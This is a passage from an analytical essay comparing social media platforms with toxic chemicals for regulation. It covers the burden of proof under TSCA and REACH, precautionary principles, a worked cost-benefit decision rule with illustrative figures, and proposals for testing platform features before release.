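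Howell has a stronger case against blanket bans. *New research shows teen social media bans might not be the answer* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, also argues that uniform rules ignore how much children differ. Food regulators face a similar problem with peanuts, which are nourishing for most people and deadly for a few. They allow peanuts to be sold but require a label, which works because a shopper with an allergy can read it before eating. A feed starts a video before the user can read a warning, so the nearest equivalent would be a setting that keeps dieting videos out until the user asks for them.

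### How freely users choose

Using TikTok is voluntary. If an adult understands a risk and prefers to take it, the state needs a better reason to interfere than it does when a factory pollutes air that people nearby have to breathe. Austin Bradford Hill also thought personal choice mattered, and wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes they enjoyed.

However, choosing to use a product, such as cigarettes, does not make it less harmful. Choice matters because it may affect what governments are entitled to do, and that depends on how free the choice is. The question is fairly easy to answer for children. Most countries already ban the sale of cigarettes to 12-year-olds, regardless of whether a particular child would become addicted.

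For young adults, some unusually direct evidence comes from the experiment in which American students wanted payment to quit alone but would rather everyone quit. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 students how much they would need to be paid to leave an app for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept, so nobody could gain by naming a false price. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The students then put a price on having all the participants at their university leave, themselves included. On average, users would pay $24 for everyone to leave TikTok and $6 for everyone to leave Instagram.

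Many of these people use the app because the others do. Among those who wanted the app gone but kept using it, 76 per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Only 5 per cent of participants wanted a world without Maps, the comparison app.

The results are less clear than the averages suggest. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on it, so the average reflects a minority with strong feelings. And while 60 per cent of TikTok users would have paid to remove it from campus, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. All the participants were students aged 18 or over. Even so, it would be hard to keep treating a person's use of Instagram as proof that she is glad it exists.

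The reply that users are compelled is weaker, at least for adults. In a survey of 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44, described in Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), only 2 per cent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Mbioh also finds a contradiction in how European law handles compulsion. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose, describes features that "stimulate" addiction, as if users react automatically. Yet in practice platforms can respond with optional switches, which rely on users making calm, rational choices.

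This may be less of a contradiction than Mbioh thinks. Someone who cannot stop watching at midnight may be able to turn autoplay off the next morning, just as people who overeat can decide not to buy biscuits. But the people in most trouble may be the least likely to turn it off.

Choosing an app is also different from choosing what it shows. Researchers at Loughborough University interviewed 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. The university's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports that the participants had looked for posts about recovery, but many of the posts they were then shown were about losing weight.

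### People who change when someone classifies them

Publicity about a behavioural harm may change how often people report it, whereas reading about kidney tumours does not make a tumour grow. If newspapers spent several years telling teenagers that social media makes them anxious and addicted, some teenagers might begin to describe ordinary sadness, or an ordinary habit, in those words. A survey would then record growing harm even if the platforms had done nothing new.

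People change in response to being studied and classified, and the classification then has to change to fit them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect in *Kinds of People* (2006), a lecture to the British Academy, and described the people classified as "moving targets". The main example in his London Review of Books essay *Making up people* is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have two or three personalities. Within a decade the average number of personalities per patient was 17. Experts taught that sexual abuse in early childhood caused the condition, and patients who learned this began to retrieve memories of abuse. The new symptoms became part of the standard description, and therapists looked for them in the next patients. Later the diagnosis changed, psychiatrists stopped expecting patients to have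 several distinct personalities, and patients stopped presenting with them.

Common diagnoses can have looping effects too. Tsou (2025) mentions people with depression who behave according to the stereotype of a depressed person, for example by expressing their depression as guilt.

There is some evidence of a loop in social media addiction, in which the label affects the people it describes. In the survey of Instagram users, 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, nine times the share with worrying symptoms. The researchers, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, suspected that news coverage explained the gap. In three years of American coverage, they found 4,383 articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". They then prompted some users in a separate group of 824 to think of their use as an addiction. These users felt less in control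 of it, and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

This is evidence for only half of the loop, because the label changed how people felt, but nobody has shown that their feelings went on to change the label. The label itself is not settled either. Social media addiction appears in neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*, and researchers also call it excessive, pathological or problematic use. Anderson and Wood studied adults and addiction, so we cannot tell from their results whether teenagers' depression scores have risen for the same reason.

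One reply is that lead's harms were behavioural too. The EPA based its limit on lead's effect on children's IQ, and Needleman also asked teachers which pupils were distractible and disorganised. Neither measure is more objective than a depression questionnaire, because psychologists design IQ tests and decide what counts as average, and fidgeting is mainly a problem for a child who has to sit in a classroom.

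But this reply overlooks that researchers can seldom hide the exposure when they study social media, because people always know whether they have quit Instagram. Soft outcomes are likely to mislead mainly when the exposure can't be hidden. The children in Needleman's study did not know how much lead was in their teeth, and neither did the teachers who rated them, so they could not adjust their behaviour or ratings to fit a theory about lead. The same problem can arise with chemicals, since residents who learn that their well is polluted may start to notice headaches they would otherwise have ignored.

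Hacking did not think that looping made a condition unreal. Hacking wrote that it would be "absolutely false" to deny that there were high-functioning autistic people in 1950, though they could not yet understand themselves in that way. Doctors and insurers have redefined obesity, another of Hacking's examples, more than once, but people can weigh themselves, and its prevalence really has risen immensely. Among the harms that critics attribute to social media, lost sleep resembles obesity because a device can record it, while addiction is closer to multiple personality. Depression is somewhere between them. Hospital records are only a partial check on it, because news coverage may also lead doctors and parents to seek help sooner.

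Philosophers disagree about how special people are in this respect. Hacking's critics reply that the standard examples of natural kinds are unstable too. Bacteria, for instance, evolve resistance to drugs. Laimann, in *Capricious Kinds*, thinks the real difficulty is that people react in ways that existing theories fail to predict. If so, regulators would need to repeat their surveys regularly and be suspicious of trends based only on self-report.

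### When other people's use is part of the exposure

A child's loss of IQ depends on the lead that gets into that child. Other people matter, because drivers who burned leaded petrol poisoned children who had never been in their cars, but they matter only through the lead they put there. Once a doctor has measured it, the neighbours' habits are irrelevant. Social media may not work like that. In symbols,

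$$\text{toxic harm to person } i = f(d_i)$$

$$\text{platform harm to person } i = g(u_i, U_{-i})$$

where $d_i$ is the dose in person $i$'s body, $u_i$ is that person's own use and $U_{-i}$ is the use of everyone around them. A girl with no account has $u_i = 0$ and can still be worse off because her classmates make their plans without her. In the student experiment, 83 per cent of those who did not use TikTok would have paid something to have it switched off across the campus, as would 56 per cent of those who did not use Instagram. These payments measure preferences, which are not the same thing as illness, but they suggest that a dose of zero does not mean an effect of zero.

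So there is no dose-response curve for one person that holds whatever everyone else is doing. Ordinary toxins do not have this property.

Platforms differ from solvents in this respect, but public health already handles the same problem with infections. A child's risk of measles depends on how many other children have had the vaccine. Epidemiologists deal with this by randomising whole villages instead of individuals, and the Bradford trial borrows the idea by restricting entire school classes.

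This premise also gives opponents of regulation little support. If the harm were entirely private, an adult who disliked Instagram could solve the problem by leaving. But when one person's use makes other people worse off, a single user's departure does not solve the problem, and economists regard such effects on others as a standard reason for a tax or a rule. Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting features that make people afraid of being left out. However, users also come for the other people. When the students heard that others at their university would be asked to leave too, the average payment they wanted for quitting TikTok fell from $55 to $39, because an emptier TikTok was worth less to them. A rule that drove away half of a teenager's friends could make the app worse for the teenager without ending the pressure to be on it.

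### Speech and benefits

Arsenic has no benefit for the people who drink it, so a limit on it may cost the water company money but takes no benefit away from customers. A limit on social media could take benefits away from users. Social media brings teenagers closer to their friends, and the Loughborough interviews suggest that feeds can help people with eating disorders as well as harm them.

This contrast depends on comparing platforms with contaminants, since many other chemicals benefit the people exposed to them. Water companies add chlorine to kill germs, though it forms by-products that may cause cancer, and doctors treat cancer with toxic drugs. Medicines regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, which often affect the same patient. A platform that benefits its users is therefore more like a drug than like arsenic in a well, and a regulator would need to measure those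 benefits as carefully as the harms.

Unlike chemicals, social media posts are speech. A regulator that set a maximum number of posts about dieting or war would be deciding what people may read, and a government could abuse that power in a way that it could not abuse a limit on benzene. This is an objection to certain remedies, and it does not show that posts are harmless. A lawful post that is valuable to most of its readers can still be dangerous to a few of them.

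### Hard and soft evidence

The argument rests on a contrast between toxicologists, who give measured doses to caged animals and examine the effects under a microscope, and psychologists, who rely on questionnaires. The contrast is real, but it does not always favour the toxicologists.

| | Toxicology | Platform research |
|---|---|---|
| Control of exposure | Complete in animals, rarely possible in people | Researchers can randomise people to quit or to see a different feed |
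| Subjects' awareness | Rats have no expectations | People know they have quit, but may not notice a change in ranking |
| The product | The same molecule for decades | A feed that may change weekly |
| The outcome | Often visible in tissue | Mostly what people report |
| The main leap | From animals to people, and from high doses to low | From weeks to years, and from individuals to whole networks |

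Toxicology and social media research are strong at different steps of risk assessment. A rat study is excellent for hazard identification because it can establish that a solvent damages the liver, and researchers can often infer how from the tissue. It is much worse at predicting how many people will fall ill at real-world doses. A deactivation experiment starts with people at their actual level of exposure and requires no extrapolation from another species. But it measures only the effect of leaving one version of one app for a few weeks, and it provides little information about the mechanism.

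The ethical limits on experiments differ less between the two kinds of harm than they seem to. Toxicologists may not give people a suspected poison, and a psychologist would have trouble persuading an ethics committee to put randomly chosen 11-year-olds on Instagram to see whether they became depressed. Both can try removing the exposure instead. This is far easier with an app, which a person can delete in seconds, than with lead. The trial that treated toddlers with a drug to remove lead left it unclear whether the drug had removed too little or been given too late.

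Platform researchers lack a good animal model. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how rewards shape animal behaviour, and Mbioh traces the European law's idea of addictive design to that work. Experiments on rats can help explain why someone keeps scrolling, but not why a girl feels ugly after seeing her friends' holiday photographs, or left out when she is not in them.

Changes to the product over time are probably the worse problem. A toxicologist can repeat a 1978 experiment on benzene because the chemical is the same, but nobody outside Meta can repeat an experiment on Instagram as it was in 2020. Companies could reduce this problem by preserving old versions of their ranking systems, or by keeping a small group of users on them for comparison.

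Scientists who study chemicals also disagree about hard and soft science. Hull (1999), in *When Something is to be Done*, describes environmental scientists who insist on laboratory proof that a chemical causes an abnormality. Others reply that laboratory studies underestimate the damage and that scientists must also study exposed populations. The first group sometimes accuses the second of inferior science, which Hull attributes to an old preference in philosophy for abstract and formal analysis over close attention to material detail. The case of PFOA partly supports both groups, because DuPont's rat studies gave the earliest warning but EPA eventually based its reference dose on studies of people.

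Good evidence of behavioural or toxic harm depends on controlling the exposure, keeping expectations out of the measurement and repeating the work. An experiment that secretly changes the ranking of a feed and records how long people sleep would therefore be more rigorous than a survey of factory workers who try to remember what they breathed in 1985. The University of Cambridge account of Orben and Matias's proposals includes Orben's suggestion that testing remedies can help to locate harms. For example, if a company turned autoplay off for half its users and they slept longer than the rest, the experiment would show both that autoplay reduces sleep and that turning it off helps.

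### What kind of difference each premise shows

Behavioural harms depend on the user as well as the product, but this makes them different from chemical harms at most in degree. Susceptibility to chemicals also varies enormously, and regulators protect susceptible people without first asking whose fault the susceptibility is. A platform that benefits some users and harms others resembles a medicine, or a food such as peanuts that is dangerous to people with allergies. For such a platform, settings, age limits and warnings seem better than bans, which seem more suitable for apps that help almost nobody.

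The fact that people choose to use a platform doesn't affect whether it can harm them, though it does make surveys harder to interpret, because unhappy people may choose to scroll more. Choice is mainly a reason to limit what governments impose on adults. That reason is weak for a 12-year-old, and weaker than it first seems for a student who would pay to have the app gone.

Looping is also a matter of degree and varies with the harm. It is a serious reason to distrust figures on social media addiction, but it casts little doubt on whether children are losing sleep or being blackmailed.

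Social media differs in kind from toxic chemicals because its effect on one person depends on other people's use. A safe dose therefore can't be worked out for one person at a time, and trials of individuals can miss the harm or exaggerate the benefit of a ban. This also strengthens the case for rules that apply to everyone at once. A second difference in kind is that platforms carry speech, but this affects only the remedy.

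The opponents' argument leaves out another difference that makes platforms look worse than chemicals. A recommender system can come close to measuring each user's weakness and adjusting the product to it, which a solvent manufacturer does not do. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a girl who is worried about her weight stops to look at posts about dieting, for example, the system may show her more of them.

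## Who has to prove harm or safety, and how much proof is enough

Existing studies don't settle how much harm Instagram does, and the same is true of many solvents. The law therefore has to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, a product stays on the market until the regulator shows that it is harmful. If the company bears the burden, the product stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe. American and European chemical laws have tried both approaches and several mixtures of the two.

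### Chemical laws as rules about proof

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) put most of the burden of proof on the EPA. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the agency began reviewing them, and companies could keep selling them untested. To require tests, the EPA had to write a regulation after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were heavily exposed to it. This meant the agency often needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide more. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

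A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it and hand over whatever safety data it had. It did not have to produce any data, and if it ran no tests, it had no unfavourable results to disclose. Only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. If EPA did nothing for 90 days, production could begin.

Banning a chemical already on sale was harder still. EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and then choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with it. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer but said EPA had not properly considered milder measures. The agency did not complete another ban under that power for more than 25 years.

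In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require EPA to reach a finding on each new chemical. The company must wait for that finding even if EPA misses its deadline. EPA can also require tests by issuing an order. For chemicals already on sale, EPA decides whether the risk is unreasonable without considering cost. If it is, EPA must act, and it considers cost only when choosing the measure. It no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" one. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the last kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. But chemicals already on sale can stay on sale while they await evaluation, so the default has not changed for most of the market.

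Europe starts from the other end. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, has the heading "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The file has to cover what the substance is, what people use it for, how to use it safely and what tests have found. The amount of testing rises with the tonnage:

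- From one tonne, the company supplies basic results, such as an Ames test.
- From 10 tonnes, it adds further toxicity tests and a chemical safety report.
- From 100 tonnes, it also proposes longer studies, such as the 90-day feeding study, which the agency must approve before anyone uses the animals.
- From 1,000 tonnes, it proposes the most demanding studies.

Quantity, a crude stand-in for exposure, triggers registration, so nobody has to suspect the substance of causing harm first. This avoids the circular requirement in the 1976 American law. The agency checks that the file is complete but does not approve the substance, and sales can usually begin three weeks later. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it had checked on the highest-volume substances lacked required information.

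REACH only partly reverses the burden of proof. The authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict a registered substance. The burden shifts fully to companies only for substances of very high concern, such as carcinogens, that the authorities have put on a special list. Companies must stop using these by a set date unless they can show that they control the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists.

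| Law and decision | What the company must supply | What the regulator must show to restrict | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA 1976, new chemical | Notice, plus any data it has | There may be an unreasonable risk | Sales begin after 90 days |
| TSCA 1976, old chemical | Usually nothing | Unreasonable risk, and no milder remedy would do | Sales continue |
| TSCA since 2016, new chemical | Notice, plus tests if ordered | Too little information, or a possible unreasonable risk | Sales do not begin |
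| TSCA since 2016, old chemical | Tests if ordered | Unreasonable risk, ignoring cost | Sales continue |
| REACH registration | A file that grows with tonnage | That the file is incomplete | Sales do not begin |
| REACH restriction | Its existing file | Unacceptable risk | Sales continue |
| REACH authorisation | Proof of control, or of benefits and no alternative | That the substance is of very high concern | Use ends on a set date |

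The European Commission is reviewing how it manages chemical risks, but according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026), no major changes to REACH are expected soon.

Today's platforms are like old chemicals under the 1976 Act, because they were in use before anyone asked for data. Even new features get easier treatment than new substances, since platforms can do their product research on the public. REACH gives substances that a company uses only for research an initial five-year exemption, but the agency can require that only the staff of named customers handle them and that none reaches the public.

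### Weak and strong precaution

REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do no harm. Article 1 bases the regulation on the precautionary principle, but versions of that principle differ greatly in what they require.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' environment summit in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". This version does not oblige governments to take any particular action, and it does not shift the burden of proof.

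A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a much stronger version of the precautionary principle in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Wingspread statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the threat to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

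The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle is closer to the Rio Declaration. Before acting, officials need a scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern. They should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with past measures in similar cases, and open to revision as evidence comes in. The Commission would make producers prove safety in some cases, but not as a general rule.

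In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier essays, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle as sensible and nearly a truism. He argues that the strong version forbids everything, because every option carries risks. If a regulator keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has proved it safe, some patients may die for lack of it. If a government gives up nuclear power as a precaution, it may burn more coal. Each precaution "raises threats of harm", so the principle prohibits it too. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, usually those that come easily to mind or involve losing something they already have.

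The objection applies to social media bans. Under the strong version of the principle, governments should keep 14-year-olds off Instagram because nobody has proved it safe for them. But they should also reject a ban, since that hasn't been proved safe either. A ban might cut a lonely gay teenager off from the only people he can talk to, and in the Australian school data, older boys who used no social media did worse than moderate users.

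Stephen Gardiner (2006) replies that the strong version of the precautionary principle should be kept for cases where nobody can estimate the odds, one option could end in catastrophe, and people have little to gain by risking it. This is coherent but hardly fits social media, which offers its users a lot and could badly harm some of them but doesn't threaten everyone with ruin. Daniel Steel (2015) would require consistency, so that a regulator may not adopt a precaution if the evidence against it is as good as the evidence that prompted it. This removes the contradiction, but it requires comparing the two risks, which is most of what Sunstein wanted.

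The legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011) reads the strong precautionary principle as forbidding an activity only until the company has made its case, as medicines law does, and a company can succeed in doing so. This seems right to me as a reading of Wingspread, whose drafters also wanted people to consider every alternative, including doing nothing. The principle still needs a reason to put the burden of proof on the company rather than on the government that wants to restrict it. The best reason is that the company can investigate harm most cheaply. Meta could recruit 35,000 users for a trial of its own products, and no university could do that without its help. That is a reason to make companies produce evidence, but it doesn't follow that they should lose whenever the evidence is unclear.

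### A rule for when to act

If precautions carry risks too, a regulator has to compare the two sides. The simplest way is to act when

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability that the harm is real, $L$ is the loss that acting would avert, and $C$ is the cost of acting, including any benefits that users lose. $L$ and $C$ have to be in the same units and cover the same period.

Two possible measures for under-16s are switching autoplay off by default and banning accounts. This example compares them using invented figures, in millions of pounds a year, and assumes a 30 per cent chance that the harm each is meant to prevent is real.

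| | Autoplay off | Account ban |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averted if the harm is real ($L$) | 100 | 400 |
| Cost ($C$) | 10 | 200 |
| Expected loss averted ($p \times L$) | 30 | 120 |
| Act? | Yes | No |
| Probability needed ($C \div L$) | 10% | 50% |

The regulator should choose the autoplay rule, even though the ban would prevent four times as much harm. The bottom row shows how much proof is enough, which depends on the measure as well as on the science. Austin Bradford Hill made the same point when he asked for more evidence against cigarettes than against a morning sickness drug. A regulator who waits until she is 95 per cent sure is therefore acting as if every measure cost 95 per cent of the harm it could prevent.

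$L$ is the loss the measure would avert, which may be much less than the total harm. Suppose £150 million of the ban's cost is lost benefits and £50 million is age checks, and that half of the children get round the ban. The loss averted then halves to £200 million and the lost benefits halve to £75 million, but the age checks still cost £50 million. $C$ is therefore £125 million, and the probability needed rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

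Public health writers tend to stress the size of $L$. Welsey-Smith and Fleming (2025), in *Debate*, argue that small effects justify precaution when nearly every teenager uses social media and many are already at risk of mental illness. It is sound to multiply a small harm by the number of teenagers exposed, but the same applies to the losses from regulation, such as a small pleasure that a rule takes from each teenager. A large $L$ also doesn't make $p$ any higher. Welsey-Smith and Fleming suggest limiting the losses from regulation by targeting it, for example by switching off autoplay or personalised advertising only on young people's accounts.

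The rule's weakness is that nobody knows these numbers. Economists can estimate the cost of age checks but would struggle to put a monetary value on a friendship, and experts who have read the same studies would give very different values of $p$. The harm may also be real but small, so a fuller calculation would give each possible size its own probability. The rule can still make people state which number they disagree about.

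### The cost of waiting and the value of being able to stop

Regulators can also wait for a better study, or act now and change their minds. Suppose that a study will settle the matter in three years, and add up the expected net benefit of each policy over ten years, again in millions of pounds:

| Policy | Autoplay off | Account ban |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and never review | 200 | −800 |
| Wait three years, then act only if the harm is real | 189 | 420 |
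| Act now, then stop after three years if it is not | 249 | 180 |

For autoplay, acting now gains 30 − 10 = £20 million in each of the first three years. After that, the regulator keeps the rule only if the harm is real, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 10) = £27 million a year for seven years. The total is 60 + 189 = £249 million, and waiting for the study would lose the £60 million from the first three years. For the ban, acting early loses £80 million a year, so waiting is better.

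Being able to repeal the measure is worth £49 million for the autoplay rule and £980 million for the ban, the differences between the top and bottom rows. A costly measure based on uncertain evidence is therefore much riskier if politicians will never repeal it. Companies can switch autoplay back on with a software update, but repealing a ban takes a vote, and by then children may have moved to other apps and companies will have paid for age checks.

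The table leaves out that harm can be irreversible. A girl who is 12 when the study starts will be 15 when it ends. If she develops an eating disorder in the meantime, a later rule will not undo it, and waiting will have cost more than £60 million. Products also spread faster than researchers can study them. Orben points out in Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check* that TikTok had 17.7 million monthly users in Britain, about 26 per cent of the population, within two years of its launch there.

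Holly and colleagues, whose review the World Health Organization's European office commissioned, cite lead, tobacco and asbestos to show the harm that waiting for convincing proof can do. These are fair warnings, but in all three cases the alarm turned out to be justified, and some alarms are false. The United States, for example, required warnings on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, and dropped them in 2000 after researchers found that the mechanism did not apply to people. False alarms may be uncommon. In 2013 a review for the European Environment Agency examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four that clearly were. However, many of the others were still in dispute or had never led to regulation, so the true rate is uncertain.

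The calculation also assumes that acting does not ruin the study. Banning all children at once would ruin it by leaving no comparison group. A regulator who introduced a rule for half of users, or one region at a time, would get some of the protection and still have a comparison group.

### Asking platforms to show that they are safe

The U.S. Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) calls for a "safety-first approach". Products would have to meet a basic safety threshold, and protections would stay in place until rigorous evidence and independent evaluation showed the products were safe. The advisory cites toys, cars and medicines as precedents.

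Those three industries carry different burdens of proof. A toy maker has an outside laboratory check each toy against a published standard. A carmaker has to fit seat belts and airbags and meet crash-test requirements, but it does not have to prove that driving is safe. A drug company has to run clinical trials and persuade the regulator that the benefits outweigh the harms. The toy and car models depend on a standard, and no one has written one for a social media feed. The drug model requires only a trial, but Facebook might not do well in one, since people who left it in the largest experiment felt slightly better. However, that experiment measured adults' mood, and people also use Facebook for other purposes, such as selling furniture and keeping in touch with relatives.

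In June 2024 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, asked Congress for a warning label to remind families that social media "has not been proved safe" (Fortune, 2024). The think tank ITIF (2024) replied that Murthy's own advisory had found too little evidence to determine whether social media harms children. But the advisory says that there is too little evidence to call social media sufficiently safe, and that there are "ample indicators" of a risk of profound harm. Both sides relied on the same gap in the evidence, which Murthy counted against the companies and ITIF counted in their favour.

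Official bodies have split in a similar way. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared the advisory with reports by the American Psychological Association and the National Academies of Sciences. The Surgeon General wanted to limit children's access further, while the National Academies warned against going beyond the data. The reports drew on similar kinds of research, but fewer than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped. The disagreement may come partly from what each body happened to read, and not only from different views about the burden of proof. Przybylski is a prominent sceptic about the harms, but his views should matter less here because the overlap is a count.

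On 29 April 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to ministers with demands that combine weak and strong precaution. It said missing data should not delay action on known problems, which is close to Rio. It also demanded that companies prove their products are safe, as they would for a toy, which is closer to Wingspread. The committee wants companies to supply the data for conclusive research as a condition of operating in the UK, the closest the letter comes to "no data, no market". It does not want injured people to have to sue rich companies after the harm is done.

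In the letter, the committee is much surer that harm exists than about what would reduce it. It heard reasonable arguments for and against age limits and found limited evidence on how well different approaches work. In the decision rule's terms, it is confident about $p$ but does not know how much of the loss any given measure would avert. This gap supports its demand for data more than it supports any particular restriction. The committee still calls for companies to design out features that can cause behavioural addiction, such as infinite scroll, for all users.

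Proving safety before sale is also different from answering for harm afterwards. Howell describes how product law came to presume that a toy maker was at fault when a toy injured a child, unless the maker could show it had taken all reasonable steps. A platform could face the same presumption without needing approval in advance. It would have to explain its precautions after something went wrong, but could keep changing its product every week until then.

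Mock (2025), in *How to Legislate in a Half-Known World*, wants proof of safety before companies operate. Mock, a lawyer who works for Haidt's campaign and used to work for Amazon, thinks legislators wrongly behave as if they were in a trial, establishing what happened, when their job is to consider what might happen and what the law should be. American courts uphold most laws that have a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and in 1993 the Supreme Court said that the connection could rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence".

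That is a good answer to anyone who says a legislature may not act without causal proof, but a poor guide to whether it should act. Judges use the test to avoid second-guessing politicians, and a foolish law can pass it. Mock concedes that courts demand much more when a law touches a fundamental right such as speech. Mock's advice to set aside money for evaluating a law and to revisit it after a fixed period is more useful, because it makes a mistaken law easier to reverse.

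### Minimum viable evidence

Orben and Matias propose something between waiting for proof and demanding it from the company. According to the University of Cambridge account and Orben's own summary, their "minimum viable evidence" system would work roughly like this:

1. A panel sets the threshold of evidence. Its members could be people from affected communities, the general public, or experts in a "science court" that makes rapid assessments.
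2. Someone checks whether adequate safety information about the product exists, or whether there is a process that could produce it quickly.
3. If the company obstructs or fails to support independent research, and is not open about its own tests, the threshold drops.
4. Once the evidence reaches the threshold, which might include reports from a public registry of harms, researchers start testing remedies. They go on studying the harm at the same time.
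5. Regulators use the results, which bear on the harm as well as on the remedy.

Suppose a panel would normally want a cohort study and a small trial before testing whether turning autoplay off helps teenagers sleep. If the company refuses to share its logs, the panel might accept the cohort study alone.

The threshold can reasonably be very low because it is for testing a remedy, not imposing it. If the chance that autoplay does harm were only 5 per cent, the rule in the earlier example would not be worth imposing, since it would avert an expected loss of £5 million a year but cost £10 million. Finding out whether autoplay does harm would still be worthwhile. A regulator who learned the truth after three years, and acted only if the harm was real, would gain an expected 7 × 0.05 × £90 million, or about £31 million, over the ten years, which is far more than a trial would cost.

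The penalty for secrecy also gives companies a reason to share data, because withholding it, as DuPont did with PFAS, would bring the experiment closer instead of protecting them.

But a company's silence is not in itself evidence of harm. Meta kept its Project Mercury results to itself, but a small company may have published nothing because it has no researchers, and a panel would have to distinguish the two cases. The proposal also requires someone who can run the test. Researchers can change what people see on X with a browser extension, but for most phone apps they would need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. Orben and Matias do not say how strong the evidence should be before a regulator makes a successful remedy compulsory.

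### The case for a default against regulation

In *Some Ways Forward*, the legal scholar Bhagwat (2025) thinks the burden of proof should be on governments, under the principle "First, do no harm". Social media carries public debate, and officials have a motive to suppress criticism of themselves. Companies lack that motive because they want as many users and as much speech as possible. Only a government can imprison people for breaking its rules, and one Indian law allows sentences of up to seven years.

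Bhagwat also thinks regulators know too little. In 2016 Facebook seemed bound to keep growing, and TikTok was unknown. Congress did not regulate the telephone until 1910, more than 30 years after its invention, whereas European regulators began writing rules for platforms barely ten years after the main ones appeared. A rule written for current products may do nothing about later ones, but companies will still have to pay to comply with it, which will be hardest for small competitors. Bhagwat would still apply general laws on competition, contracts and injuries to platforms, and would support a federal privacy law.

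The point about officials' motives is a strong objection to rules about content, but a much weaker one to a rule on autoplay, because making teenagers press play doesn't help a minister stay in office. The digital rights group EFF made a similar complaint about Murthy's warning label, which it regarded as the government labelling speech as dangerous. In the decision rule, the danger of censorship adds to $C$, far more for some measures than for others.

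Rapid change makes social media platforms harder to regulate, but it also makes it harder to show that they will be safe. Nobody can say that TikTok will be safe in three years without being able to predict what it will be like. This is a reason to prefer rules that are easy to reverse, or requirements that companies supply data, which remain useful when the product changes.

"First, do no harm" is itself a strong precautionary principle aimed at regulation, so Sunstein's objection applies to it too. A government that leaves platforms unregulated until it can prove a rule is safe is also taking a risk, and children bear part of it.

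## How chemical-style controls would work on a platform

Chemical regulators test substances before sale, restrict their uses, keep some people away from them and label them. They also publish data on the chemicals that factories release. Governments are trying versions of these controls on platforms, and some researchers would go further and limit what recommender systems may be designed to optimize. A control can fail even if the case against the product is sound. Most Australian children under 16, for example, still use apps for which the law now sets a minimum age of 16.

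### Testing before release

A company that wanted to add a feature would test it on a sample of users and send the results to a regulator, who could allow the feature, ask for changes or refuse it. Other users would not get the feature until the regulator allowed it.

European law already has a mild version of this. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks they pose. In April 2024 TikTok was offering people in France and Spain an app called TikTok Lite, which gave them points for watching videos and liking posts. The European Commission suspected that TikTok had skipped the assessment and opened a case, without having to show that the rewards had harmed anyone. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it promised to keep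 them out of the EU permanently.

The proposed EU KIDS Act would go further. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), very large platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children and submit compliance plans for independent audit before introducing relevant features. The Commission proposed the law on 17 September 2026, and it still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Auditing a plan is a much weaker check than a trial because, unless the final law also requires trials, an auditor could approve a feature whose effects on children nobody had measured.

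### A trial of infinite scroll

Infinite scroll is a good feature to test because it is clear how it might do harm. If it removes the points where teenagers would naturally stop, they should stay on later and sleep less. The following trial uses invented figures.

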